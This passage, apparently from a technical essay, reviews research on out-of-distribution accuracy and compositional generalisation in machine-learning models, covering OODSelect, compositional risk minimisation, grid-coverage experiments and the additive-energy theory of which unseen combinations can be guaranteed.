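The choice of models also had this effect on the real data. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and pooled all ten networks in one plot, they got the vertical line that Wenzel's group had reported. Many studies choose their models by test accuracy before plotting them, which discards the models that could have shown a trade-off.

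Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often higher test accuracy goes with lower accuracy after a shift. They found this pattern to some extent on four of five further data sets. One was Waterbirds, whose designers built the conflict into the data. On yearbook portraits from different periods, described in the supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, the trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. On hospital readmissions, it was mostly positive throughout. These results refute the idea that the two accuracies always rise together, but they give little indication of how likely the pattern is on a new data set.

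### A falling line inside a rising one

Accuracy after a shift is also an average over many kinds of input. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which classifiers with higher test accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later used a method they call OODSelect to look for such subsets in the standard benchmarks (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025).

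They began by training many models on the same data, between 710 and 4,200 for each data set. The image models ran from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. The researchers recorded each model's test accuracy and whether it classified each shifted example correctly. OODSelect then searches for S examples on which the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy after the shift is as low as possible. (A correlation runs from −1, a perfect falling line, to 1, a perfect rising one, and the researchers again use probit-transformed accuracies.)

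Nobody could try every subset of 71,433 X-rays. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σ s_j)²,

where the second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight near S. The researchers ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to pick the best configuration, and computed the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

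For the chest X-rays, the models learnt from four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormal finding. The shifted data came from a fifth collection, from a single institution. Across all its images, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, though the appendix lists −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. It was −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 images and about zero on one of 60,000.

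For each data set, the next table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for an inverse line. The figures come from the appendix. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Shifted data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
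|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
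| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

A model can do worse than another on three quarters of the images and still do better overall. Suppose one model gets 80% of the 55,000 X-rays right and 50% of the other 16,433, while a second gets 78% and 70%. The second model is worse on the larger subset, but its overall accuracy is 76%, compared with 73% for the first.

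The percentages in the table are easy to misread because a large inverse subset may consist mostly of images that don't affect the ranking of models. Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 images, and every model classifies another 29,000 correctly. Pooling the two sets doesn't change the correlation before the probit transform, because the 29,000 images add the same number of correct answers to every model's total.

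### How much can a hand-picked subset prove?

An optimiser that can choose among tens of thousands of images will probably find a subset on which the better models do worse. It could do this even if every model answered at random, by selecting the images that the weaker models happened to get right. The natural objection to OODSelect is that it does the same thing on a larger scale.

The split between models answers this version of the objection. The negative correlations recurred in models that the optimiser had not used, which would not happen if they came from lucky guesses by one set of models. Because closely related networks might make the same lucky guesses, Salaudeen and colleagues also separated whole families, for example by putting ResNets on one side of the split and vision transformers on the other. On the chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the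 conclusion.

Other controls test whether the subset's size or difficulty explains the reversal. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, so size does not explain it. The 55,000 X-rays that models most often misclassified also gave 0.84, so difficulty does not explain it at that size either. The difficulty control is weaker for small subsets. The correlation is exactly zero for the 1,000 hardest X-rays, probably because every model misclassifies all of them and their accuracies therefore don't differ. For the 7,500 hardest, the correlation is already negative at −0.44, though OODSelect reaches −0.98 at that size.

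Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, a network that turns images into numerical descriptions. This method often gave positive correlations and never revealed the negative ones. The mix of labels did not explain the X-ray result, since 39% of the subset and 38% of the whole set had no finding.

I would put less weight on their check for outliers.

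The researchers write that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and CivilComments. But at hospital 5 and on PACS, the rank correlation for the subset in the table is positive, so the inverse line there probably depends on a few extreme models. PACS was already the weakest case, with 250 images and a correlation right at the threshold.

A larger part of the objection remains, because the researchers split the models but not the images, so the search and the final test used the same X-rays. To show that the pattern would recur among next month's patients, researchers would need a rule that picks out the affected patients without first looking at thousands of models' answers. In the hospital's records, a category called "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole set, and the proportions by sex and race also differed, but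 differences of this size are too small to define a group. For the ordinary photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

A falling line also does not show what caused it. Wrong labels would produce one too, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. A result from Salaudeen and colleagues counts against this explanation. They tested vision-language models with no special training on these data sets, and on the X-ray subset their correlation was 0.94. If wrong labels were the cause, the better vision-language models should also have done worse. The reversal seems to come from what the other models learnt from their training data, as it would with a shortcut, though the vision-language models may have seen the public images before.

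Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the rising line "can be" an artefact of aggregation in their conference abstract. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, goes further in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across models does not support that on its own. At a correlation of −0.60, many models lie far from the fitted line, and the one with the best test score may do quite well on the subset.

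### Choosing between two models

Suppose a developer has two models and knows only their test scores. If the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the model with the higher test score is also better after the shift in a fraction

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of randomly chosen pairs. For all the chest X-rays, with r = 0.86, that is 83% of pairs. On the subset with r = −0.60, it is 30%. The same test score is therefore decent evidence about the average patient and misleading evidence about some patients.

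Developers, though, usually choose between good models with similar scores rather than random pairs, and then it matters a great deal how closely the models follow the line. Suppose two test scores differ by a fifth of the standard deviation across all models. The higher-scoring model would also be better after the shift about 99% of the time with the R² of 0.996 that Miller and colleagues found for ImageNet-V2, but only 59% of the time with r = 0.86. These percentages apply only if the test scores are exact. If the gap is within the test's margin of error, it is uncertain which model is better even on the training distribution.

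Results on Camelyon show that a high correlation may be little help in choosing between models. Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 between test accuracy and accuracy at the two held-out hospitals. Yet Miller and colleagues saw accuracies after the shift range from 50% to 95% among models with the same test score, and Teney and colleagues found cases in which accuracy after the shift fell as test accuracy rose. A correlation across models ranging from poor to excellent can be high even when it vanishes among the excellent ones.

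A higher test score is a good reason to prefer a model when the new data come from nearly the same process as the old, as with a rebuilt test set. When the data come from a new hospital or a new camera, a higher score is only a reason to consider the model. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions, which also means keeping some models that score a point or two lower on the ordinary test.

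A few hundred labelled examples from the new conditions can often show which of two models is more accurate there. The developer runs both models on them and counts only the examples that exactly one model gets right. If there are 60 such examples, two equally accurate models would split them 40 to 20 or more unevenly less than 2% of the time. The developer can repeat the count for each group that matters, as long as they know which groups those are and have examples of them.

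## What happens with combinations that training rarely or never showed?

Extra weight in training can help with a rare group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, but not with a group that has no images. To measure the effect of a missing group, Mahajan and colleagues took standard data sets for subpopulation shift, deleted one group from the training and validation data, trained on the rest, and tested on the original test set, which contained every group. They did this for each group in turn and averaged the results. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, first with all groups present and then averaged over the runs with one group missing. Group DRO trains to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, and CRM (compositional risk minimisation) is the researchers' own method.

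| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% → 43.0% | 87.3% → 42.3% | 86.0% → 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% → 39.0% | 91.0% → 67.8% | 89.0% → 81.8% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 63.0% → 60.5% | 80.7% → 63.8% | 74.7% → 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% → 7.5% | 57.0% → 34.3% | 74.7% → 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% → 55.9% | 64.7% → 61.6% | 70.0% → 67.9% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO led ordinary training by 25 points when the training data included every group, but the lead disappeared when one group was missing. On MultiNLI, ordinary training classified only 7.5% of the worst group correctly, while its average accuracy was still 68.4%. Accuracy on the developer's usual test set would have been even higher, because a random sample of the same data would also lack the missing group.

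In the run without waterbirds on land, the remaining training images still include landbirds on water, so the network can't rely on the background alone and has to learn something about the birds. But two different rules are right on every remaining training image. One calls a bird a waterbird if it has the shape of a waterbird, and the other also requires water behind it. They disagree only on waterbirds on land, so no reweighting of the training images can favour the first rule over the second.

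Some of the average fall in the table comes from a shortage of data rather than from the missing combination. Deleting the waterbirds on water leaves only 56 waterbirds in the whole training set, so in that run the network has to learn the class from very few examples. The size of the fall also varies a lot. On MetaShift, ordinary training lost only 2.5 points.

CRM does better because it scores a combination by adding up one term for each attribute, so it can score combinations that were absent from training. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI it had little advantage over two simpler methods that correct for group frequencies, the better of which reached 75.5% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on MultiNLI. On CelebA it led the next best method by 14 points, and by 28.9 points when Mahajan and colleagues added three more attributes. However, CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training example,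 and it can still fail badly. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 31.0% when the training data lacked the group whose absence hurt most.

### Filling in a grid

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the share of combinations that training covers to see how accuracy depends on it, which deleting one group at a time doesn't reveal. They used pairs of attributes, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, so the combinations form a grid of n × n cells. The training set includes k cells for each value, and the test set uses the others. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, each colour appears with two shapes and each shape with two colours, so training covers 8 of the 16 cells. Images within a cell differ in other respects, such as position and rotation.

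The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to name both attributes. They kept the version of each network that did best on the test combinations. No developer could choose a version this way in practice, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

With n = 3 and k = 2, training covers six of the nine cells. The networks identified both attributes almost perfectly on those six, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the other three. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at identifying the digit fell by around 78%. In every data set, accuracy fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one attribute but by far more for another. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because a network that can easily detect the colour may use it to predict the shape.

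Uselis and colleagues then tried more data of the same kind. With n = 3 and k = 1, they increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to 120,000 for two of the data sets. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

That is a severe test, because each value has only one partner when k = 1. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the labels "red" and "square" always occur together, and the network can't learn from the images which property each label refers to. The experiment shows that more images of the same combinations can't supply this missing information, but it leaves open whether more images help when each value has several partners.

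Adding combinations did help. Accuracy rose when the researchers increased k on a grid of fixed size. It also rose when they left out just one partner per value and increased n. They describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | What the network's features contain | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Attributes hard to tell apart | About the level of guessing |
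| 25–75% | Both attributes fully readable | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Both attributes readable, each adding its own part | Over 90% on most data sets |

To find out what the features contained, the researchers trained a new linear classifier on them, using examples of every combination. In the middle phase, this classifier identified both attributes perfectly. So the network had already extracted the colour and shape of an unseen combination, but its final layer misclassified them.

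In the last phase, the features have a simpler structure, in which the list of numbers that represents a red square is close to a "red" part plus a "square" part. The red part is about the same for every shape, so a boundary between red and blue that the network learnt from squares and circles also works for triangles.

### More images or more combinations?

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares quantity with coverage more cleanly, using image generation. The researchers trained small diffusion models to draw simple shapes on request and used a program to check the results. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. The researchers fixed the total number of training images, so covering more combinations meant showing fewer images of each.

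Accuracy on unseen combinations of colour and shape rose with coverage at every training set size tested, from 5,000 to 15,000 images. At fixed coverage, adding more images per combination didn't consistently improve accuracy. The next table covers another set of models, each trained on about 15,000 images. An image counts as correct only if both the colour and the shape are right.

| Shapes | Colours | Share of combinations in training | Colours seen per shape, on average | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
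|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 38% |
| 8 | 8 | 25% | 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% (one run) |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 or 8 | 8 or 16 | 50% or 75% | 6 to 12 | 100% in all six settings |

In the first row, each combination has about 1,900 images, and the model's accuracy is 38%. With the same four shapes and eight colours at 75% coverage, each combination has about 600 images, and accuracy rises to 100%. Which combinations were left out mattered less than how many. Across five random selections of combinations at 50% coverage, accuracy was 100% four times and 87.5% once.

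The first four rows all have 25% coverage, yet accuracy ranges from 38% to 100%. This is weak evidence that the number of partners each value has matters more than the share of the grid covered. Results with two partners varied greatly between runs, and Sethi and colleagues point out that twelve settings are too few to separate the effect of the number of partners from that of the total number of combinations.

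It would be useful to know whether the number of partners per value or the percentage of pairs covered matters, because the two diverge as the grid grows. On an eight-by-eight grid, six partners per value is the same as 75% coverage, so results from small experiments can fit either explanation. On a grid of 1,000 nouns by 1,000 adjectives, six partners per noun would take 6,000 pairs, while 75% coverage would take 750,000. A developer could deliberately collect the missing pairs if a few partners per value were enough, but reaching 75% coverage would be nearly impossible with three or four attributes.

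Some attributes are also harder to combine than others. When coverage of colour-count combinations rose from 25% to 75%, the models' accuracy at drawing the right number of objects rose from 38.2% to 97.4%. More coverage did not help with shape and count. At 75% coverage, the models drew the right shape only 10.0% of the time, mostly because the objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. Attributes that are independent in a grid of combinations can still interfere with each other in an image.

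The cases above involve new combinations of familiar values. When one value is unfamiliar, a model can also get the familiar ones wrong. Sethi and colleagues asked a model trained on size, position, shape and colour to place objects outside the range of positions it had seen. It never got the position right, and its accuracy on shape fell from 100% to 32%, although the requested shapes were all familiar. An unfamiliar size caused no such drop in accuracy on the other three attributes.

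### Near and distant combinations

With three or more attributes, some new combinations are closer to the training data than others. Suppose a model is tested on a small blue cube, and training included none. The nearest training example shares two of the three attributes if training included large blue cubes, but only one if it included no blue cubes, no small cubes and no small blue objects.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) used this distance to grade the difficulty of tests in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They trained more than 5,000 vision models on six data sets, from simple drawn shapes to photographs of real objects. Nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none did well on unfamiliar values. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of attributes that the test examples shared with training.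 On two of the data sets, most models scored close to 100% when every test example shared at least two attributes with some training example, but did poorly when some test examples shared only one.

A score on "unseen combinations" means little unless the testers report how they chose the combinations. If they hold out only one corner of a grid of five attributes, every test example still has close neighbours in the training data, and the score will overstate how well the model handles new combinations.

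Reported accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. Camposampiero and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every attribute was right. A model that gets each of five attributes right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right on 59% of images. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 11.3% on unseen combinations in I-RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzle images, and 24.7% on those in CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes.

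Training up to 240 times longer made little difference, but changing the architecture helped. Giving each attribute its own network raised the two scores to 76.1% and 54.0%, but made the model four to seven times as large. Separating only the first layer and sharing the rest gave 66.2% and 54.3% with at most 16% more parameters. Across the six data sets, this smaller design gained about 23 points on average. Like CRM, it requires developers to know the attributes in advance and label them.

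The evidence on pretrained networks is mixed. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. They kept both networks fixed and trained a small classifier on their features. Both beat a network trained from scratch, and the best model on each data set exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute. CLIP was stronger on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Neither was perfect, but both improved when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

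Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. They let the new training change all the parameters, which may have damaged useful features. The choice of ImageNet is a less likely explanation, because Uselis and colleagues found that an ImageNet network whose parameters were kept fixed beat the one trained from scratch.

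### Sequences of operations

Language researchers had already built tests of this kind. In SCAN (2018), a network must translate short commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in CFQ (2020), it must translate questions into database queries. Both benchmarks test the network on new combinations of familiar parts. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) credits them with exposing the failure early.

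In later work on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, some researchers found almost perfect recombination and others found almost none. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations to six letters. Each input gave the letters and named the operations in order. Some models learnt only from final answers, while others learnt to write down the result of each step.

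In one version, each operation replaces every letter according to its own random table, so different sequences of operations almost always have different effects. Models trained on final answers got 0% of the unseen sequences right, even those with only two operations, while models that wrote down each step were nearly perfect.

In another version, the operations were ordinary ones, such as sorting the letters or finding the most frequent letter. The models trained on final answers did much better here, but mostly because they had learnt to recognise familiar tasks described by a different sequence of operations. For example, sorting the letters and then finding the most frequent one gives the same result as finding it without sorting. These models scored 70% when every unseen sequence had an equivalent in training, but only 4% when none did.

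The models that wrote down their steps avoided this problem, but their accuracy still fell as the test placed operations in positions where they had seldom appeared in training. Writing out the steps breaks a new sequence into familiar operations, but an operation in an unfamiliar position is still a new combination.

Pruthi and colleagues tested two larger models. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 with one billion parameters depended on equivalent sequences in the same way. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which had to predict the output of real programs, improved substantially when its fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only minimally when it did not. With real programs the researchers could not control for every other difference, and they don't claim that equivalence explains the entire gain.

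In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model can learn skills separately and then combine them. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Some models trained on single tasks, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of insertions and deletions. Both groups trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10. The researchers then tested them on problems of length up to 30.

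Training on single operations improved accuracy on those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest in a task that required the model to work through separate branches and combine their results. All the models were nearly perfect on the task's individual operations, but as the task grew, the accuracy of those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task.

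Part of the reason is that errors compound. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time, with independent errors, completes 30 in a row correctly only 55% of the time. But He and colleagues also found that models trained on single operations gained little on sequences that switched between insertion and deletion. In training, these models had never had to continue from the result of a different operation.

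These experiments used models with four to eight billion parameters and deliberately excluded models already heavily trained in reasoning, so they don't show that a frontier model would fail at the same tasks. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to nest string operations.

### Skilled behaviour leaves gaps

Combinations are often missing because of how people collected the data. In the car example, the drivers stayed home on rainy nights. Nam and colleagues found a similar gap in the data for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Developers often train these models on recordings of an expert performing a task.

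In one such task, an agent pushes a block to a target. In the recordings, the expert moves towards the block whenever it is far away. A world model can therefore predict these recordings well by always predicting an approach, largely ignoring the action it receives as input. Nam and colleagues then used the same model to plan for a different task, avoiding the block. Each position and movement was familiar, but the recordings rarely showed the agent moving away from the block, and the model did poorly.

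Failures of this kind appeared in several environments and several types of world model. Performance still dropped when the model received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, so poor vision was not the only cause. Recording more experts doing the same task would add data but leave much of the gap, because good experts avoid the same mistakes.

### Does scale remove the problem?

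The experiments so far used small models or narrow data, and many people expect the problem to shrink as models and datasets grow. A large model trained on much of the internet has been exposed to far more combinations than any of these grids contain, and it may have learnt parts it can reuse. Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued for this view in their 2025 paper, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Pruthi and colleagues group the paper with work in which success depends on suitable coverage of the parts and their combinations.

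The most striking evidence for scale in 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, people can solve all of its environments. When the benchmark was released in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These gains show that the March score was not a limit on what such models could do with unfamiliar tasks.

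The September result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

Even the lower score is a large gain, but its cause is unclear. Unlike the grid experiments, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't control which combinations were in a model's training data. The score may have risen because the newer models are better at recombining what they learned, or because their developers trained them on a wider range of puzzles, which would be a gain in coverage.

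Image generators have also improved, though unevenly. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained models on prompts for red circles and arrows with specified properties, such as position, direction and size. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 placed the object in the requested part of the image 11.5% of the time, which is about chance for nine possible positions. FLUX.2 klein, released in 2026, did so 89.4% of the time. It also drew arrows in the requested direction 74.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. None of the eight models matched the requested size better than chance. Since the training data are unknown, the gains can't be attributed specifically to model size, data or design.

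"Scale" can mean more parameters, more examples or more combinations, and training larger models on more internet data usually increases all three. The controlled experiments suggest that more examples of the same combinations will not make a model reliable on new ones. They provide much less evidence about adding parameters, because the models were small. Pruthi and colleagues found similar results with 3 and 12 layers, but a frontier model is many thousands of times larger than either.

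Larger web collections cover more combinations, but coverage grows slowly. Uselis and colleagues mapped which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Most of the possible pairs never appeared, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". For example, a thousand nouns, a thousand adjectives and a hundred settings make 100 million combinations, so 400 million images would provide only four of each if they were spread evenly. Real collections have millions of pictures of common scenes and none of many rare ones.

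A model may still succeed on a combination missing from its training data. If it needs to see each noun with only a handful of partners, a web collection may already contain enough pairs for most common words, and large models would then handle most new pairs of those words. If the required share of possible pairs stays near 75%, even much larger collections would fall short. The small experiments can't show which is true, and neither can the benchmark gains of 2026, because the benchmarks don't separate new combinations from familiar ones.

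A developer who trains the model can test this by removing a combination from the training data, retraining, and measuring how much accuracy on that combination falls, as Mahajan and colleagues did. A customer who buys a model with undisclosed training data can't run this test. If the model recognises a melted apple, it may have combined "melted" with "apple", or it may have seen a picture of one in training, so the customer can't tell from the correct answer how well the model will do on the next unusual pair.

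## When can success on unseen combinations be proved?

A model may give the right answer on a combination absent from training, but nobody can prove that it will without assuming something about how the attributes combine. In an invented example, doctors know how much each of two drugs lowers a patient's blood pressure, but no patient has taken both.

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
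| Without drug A | 0 | 8 |
| With drug A | 10 | ? |

Let a be 1 for patients who take drug A and 0 for the rest, and let b do the same for drug B. The formula 10a + 8b fits the three known cells and predicts 18 for the fourth. But 10a + 8b + c × ab fits them equally well for any number c, because ab is zero in all three. If c is −8, drug B adds nothing for a patient already on drug A. If c is 40, the pair could be dangerous. A million more patients in the known cells would make the estimates of 0, 8 and 10 more precise but would not help estimate c.

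Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. If ten cells are missing, all 1,024 ways to fill them agree with the training data. Any learning method has to pick one, and averaged over all the possibilities, it gets five of the ten cells right. A proof therefore needs an assumption that rules out the alternatives. The usual assumption is that the attributes' effects add up, which here means that c is zero.

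### Adding energies instead of pixels

Theorists first studied additive functions, which are sums of one term per attribute. Mahajan and colleagues credit Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma with early results of this kind in 2022. In 2023, Thaddäus Wiedemer and others allowed the terms to combine in other ways, but the learner had to know the combining rule in advance.

Images rarely fit this description, because a pixel in a photograph is not the sum of a colour contribution and a shape contribution. Mahajan and colleagues instead assume that the attributes add up in the logarithm of the probability. They give each attribute an energy, E_i(x, z_i), which is high when the image x fits the attribute value z_i badly. The probability of an image within the group z is then

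p(x|z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z),

where Z(z) is whatever number makes the probabilities total one. This is called an additive energy distribution. Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so an image is likely only if it fits every attribute at once. A picture of a waterbird on land has to fit one term for the bird and another for the background. Each term can be as complicated as necessary, but no term may depend on the bird and the background together.

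Waterbirds comes close to meeting this condition because each image is a bird pasted onto a background. Natural photographs may not meet it. For example, a cormorant on land often stands with its wings spread to dry, a pose that is rare among cormorants on water and among landbirds anywhere. A model that adds up what it learnt from those groups would assign the pose a low probability.

### Which missing groups are within reach

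Additivity helps only with some missing groups. To find out which, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a list of zeros and ones. In Waterbirds, the first two entries give the bird (1, 0 for a waterbird and 0, 1 for a landbird) and the last two give the background (1, 0 for water and 0, 1 for land). A waterbird on land is (1, 0, 0, 1). If that group is missing, the other three reproduce its code as landbird on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water:

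(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

The weights here are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to one. The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of groups whose codes are weighted sums of the training codes, where the weights can be negative but must add up to one.

Now suppose that training contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Weighting the first group by w and the second by 1 − w gives (w, 1 − w, w, 1 − w). A waterbird on land needs a 1 in the first place and a 0 in the third, but both places equal w, so of the four groups, the hull contains only the two seen in training. Because bird and background always change together in this data, a model could shift part of the energy from the bird term to the background term and fit the training images just as well.

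With two attributes, the combinations form a grid, with one attribute's values as rows and the other's as columns. Training cells that share a row or column are linked, and chains of links group them into clusters. The hull contains exactly the cells where a row and a column from the same cluster cross. On a six-by-six grid, training on one full row and one full column (11 cells) puts all 36 cells in the hull. Training on two three-by-three blocks with no row or column in common (18 cells) puts only those 18 in the hull.

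Mahajan and colleagues also proved that the guarantee cannot be extended beyond this boundary. For a group outside the hull, they construct an additive model that matches every training group perfectly but is wrong about the missing one. Even unlimited images of the training groups would not be enough to detect the error.

### From three groups to a fourth

The proof for groups inside the hull is short. Suppose the learned probabilities match the true ones in every training group. Taking logarithms, the learned energy of each training group equals its true energy plus a constant that doesn't depend on the image. Combine these equations using the weights from the hull. Because energies are additive, the learned energies combine into the learned energy of the missing group, and the true energies combine into its true energy. The two again differ only by a constant, which Z(z) absorbs because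 probabilities must total one. For the missing waterbirds, this gives

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant.

The first two terms on the right measure how much better the image fits a land background than a water background, as learnt from landbirds. The formula applies that difference to waterbirds.

Ordinary training does not make this step, even when the model learns the training data perfectly. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Each point has two attributes, each −1 or +1, which together define four groups. The points in each group are scattered around the position given by their attributes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The training data include three groups in equal proportion and omit the one at (−1, −1).

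A new point at (−1, −1) is equally far from the groups at (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the more distant group at (+1, +1) adds a little weight to +1 for the first attribute. The best possible classifier for the training data therefore gives a 53% chance that the first attribute is +1. If the fourth group is as common as the others when the classifier is used, the correct calculation gives an 88% chance that the first attribute is −1.

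### The two steps of compositional risk minimisation

A developer could in principle learn p(x|z) for each training group and use the formula above, but would have to calculate Z(z), an integral over every possible image, throughout training. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM), the method that held up best when Mahajan and colleagues removed groups from training, uses a classifier to get the same result.

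In the first step, a network learns to name the whole group, such as "landbird on water". Its score for group z is

−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m) + log p(z) − B(z),

where p(z) is the group's share of the training data and B(z) is an offset that the network learns separately for each group.

The second step changes the scores without retraining the network. Developers replace p(z) with the share they expect in use, or with equal shares if they have no better estimate. They also replace B(z) with a new offset, B*(z), calculated for every group, including the missing ones. To classify the bird, they add each bird type's probabilities over both backgrounds.

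The new offset is necessary because B(z) stands in for log Z(z), and the network has no examples from which to learn it for a missing group. CRM estimates it from the training images it does have:

B*(z) = log of the average, over training images x, of exp(−E(x, z)) / D(x).

Here E(x, z) is the total energy of group z, and D(x) is the sum of exp(score) over the training groups. If the first step went well, D(x) is proportional to the probability of the image in the training data. Dividing by D(x) corrects for some kinds of image being more common in that data than others, so the average approximates the integral over all images.

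To test how much the extrapolation matters, Mahajan and colleagues also ran CRM with the offsets learned in the first step. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over the runs with one group missing, was 55.7% with the learned offsets and 78.7% with the extrapolated ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 30.4% and 58.7%. Across six data sets, extrapolating the offsets raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 28 points. With the learned offsets, CRM did worse than ordinary training on MetaShift, CivilComments and NICO++, so an additive network alone is not enough.

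In the runs that left out waterbirds on land, the case worked through above, the full method had a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 38.3% for ordinary training.

Besides additivity, the guarantee requires that the classifier from the first step give exactly the right probabilities for every possible image, and that developers know how common each group is in use. The requirement for exact probabilities is especially demanding because training contains few images that look like waterbirds on land, yet CRM's performance on the missing group depends on the classifier's scores for such images. The estimate of B*(z) also depends heavily on those few images.

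Even when every condition holds, the proof shows only that the model gives the best possible answer, which may still be wrong. In the example with points in a plane, the groups overlap so much that even the best classifier gets the first attribute right only 84% of the time.

### How many combinations are enough?

With m attributes of d values each, there are d^m combinations, but the hull of far fewer can cover them all. The codes vary in m(d − 1) independent directions, so m(d − 1) + 1 well-chosen combinations are enough. For five attributes of ten values each, that is 46 of the 100,000 combinations.

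Developers rarely get to choose so carefully, so Mahajan and colleagues also worked out what happens when the training combinations are random. They proved that if every combination is equally likely to be drawn, then

2c(md + d ln d)

draws bring all the combinations into the hull with probability above 1 − 1/c, provided that d is "sufficiently large". With five attributes of ten values and c = 10, about 1,460 draws suffice with probability above 0.9. It is unclear whether ten values count as sufficiently large, but a version in the paper's appendix has no such condition and requires about 1,660 draws.

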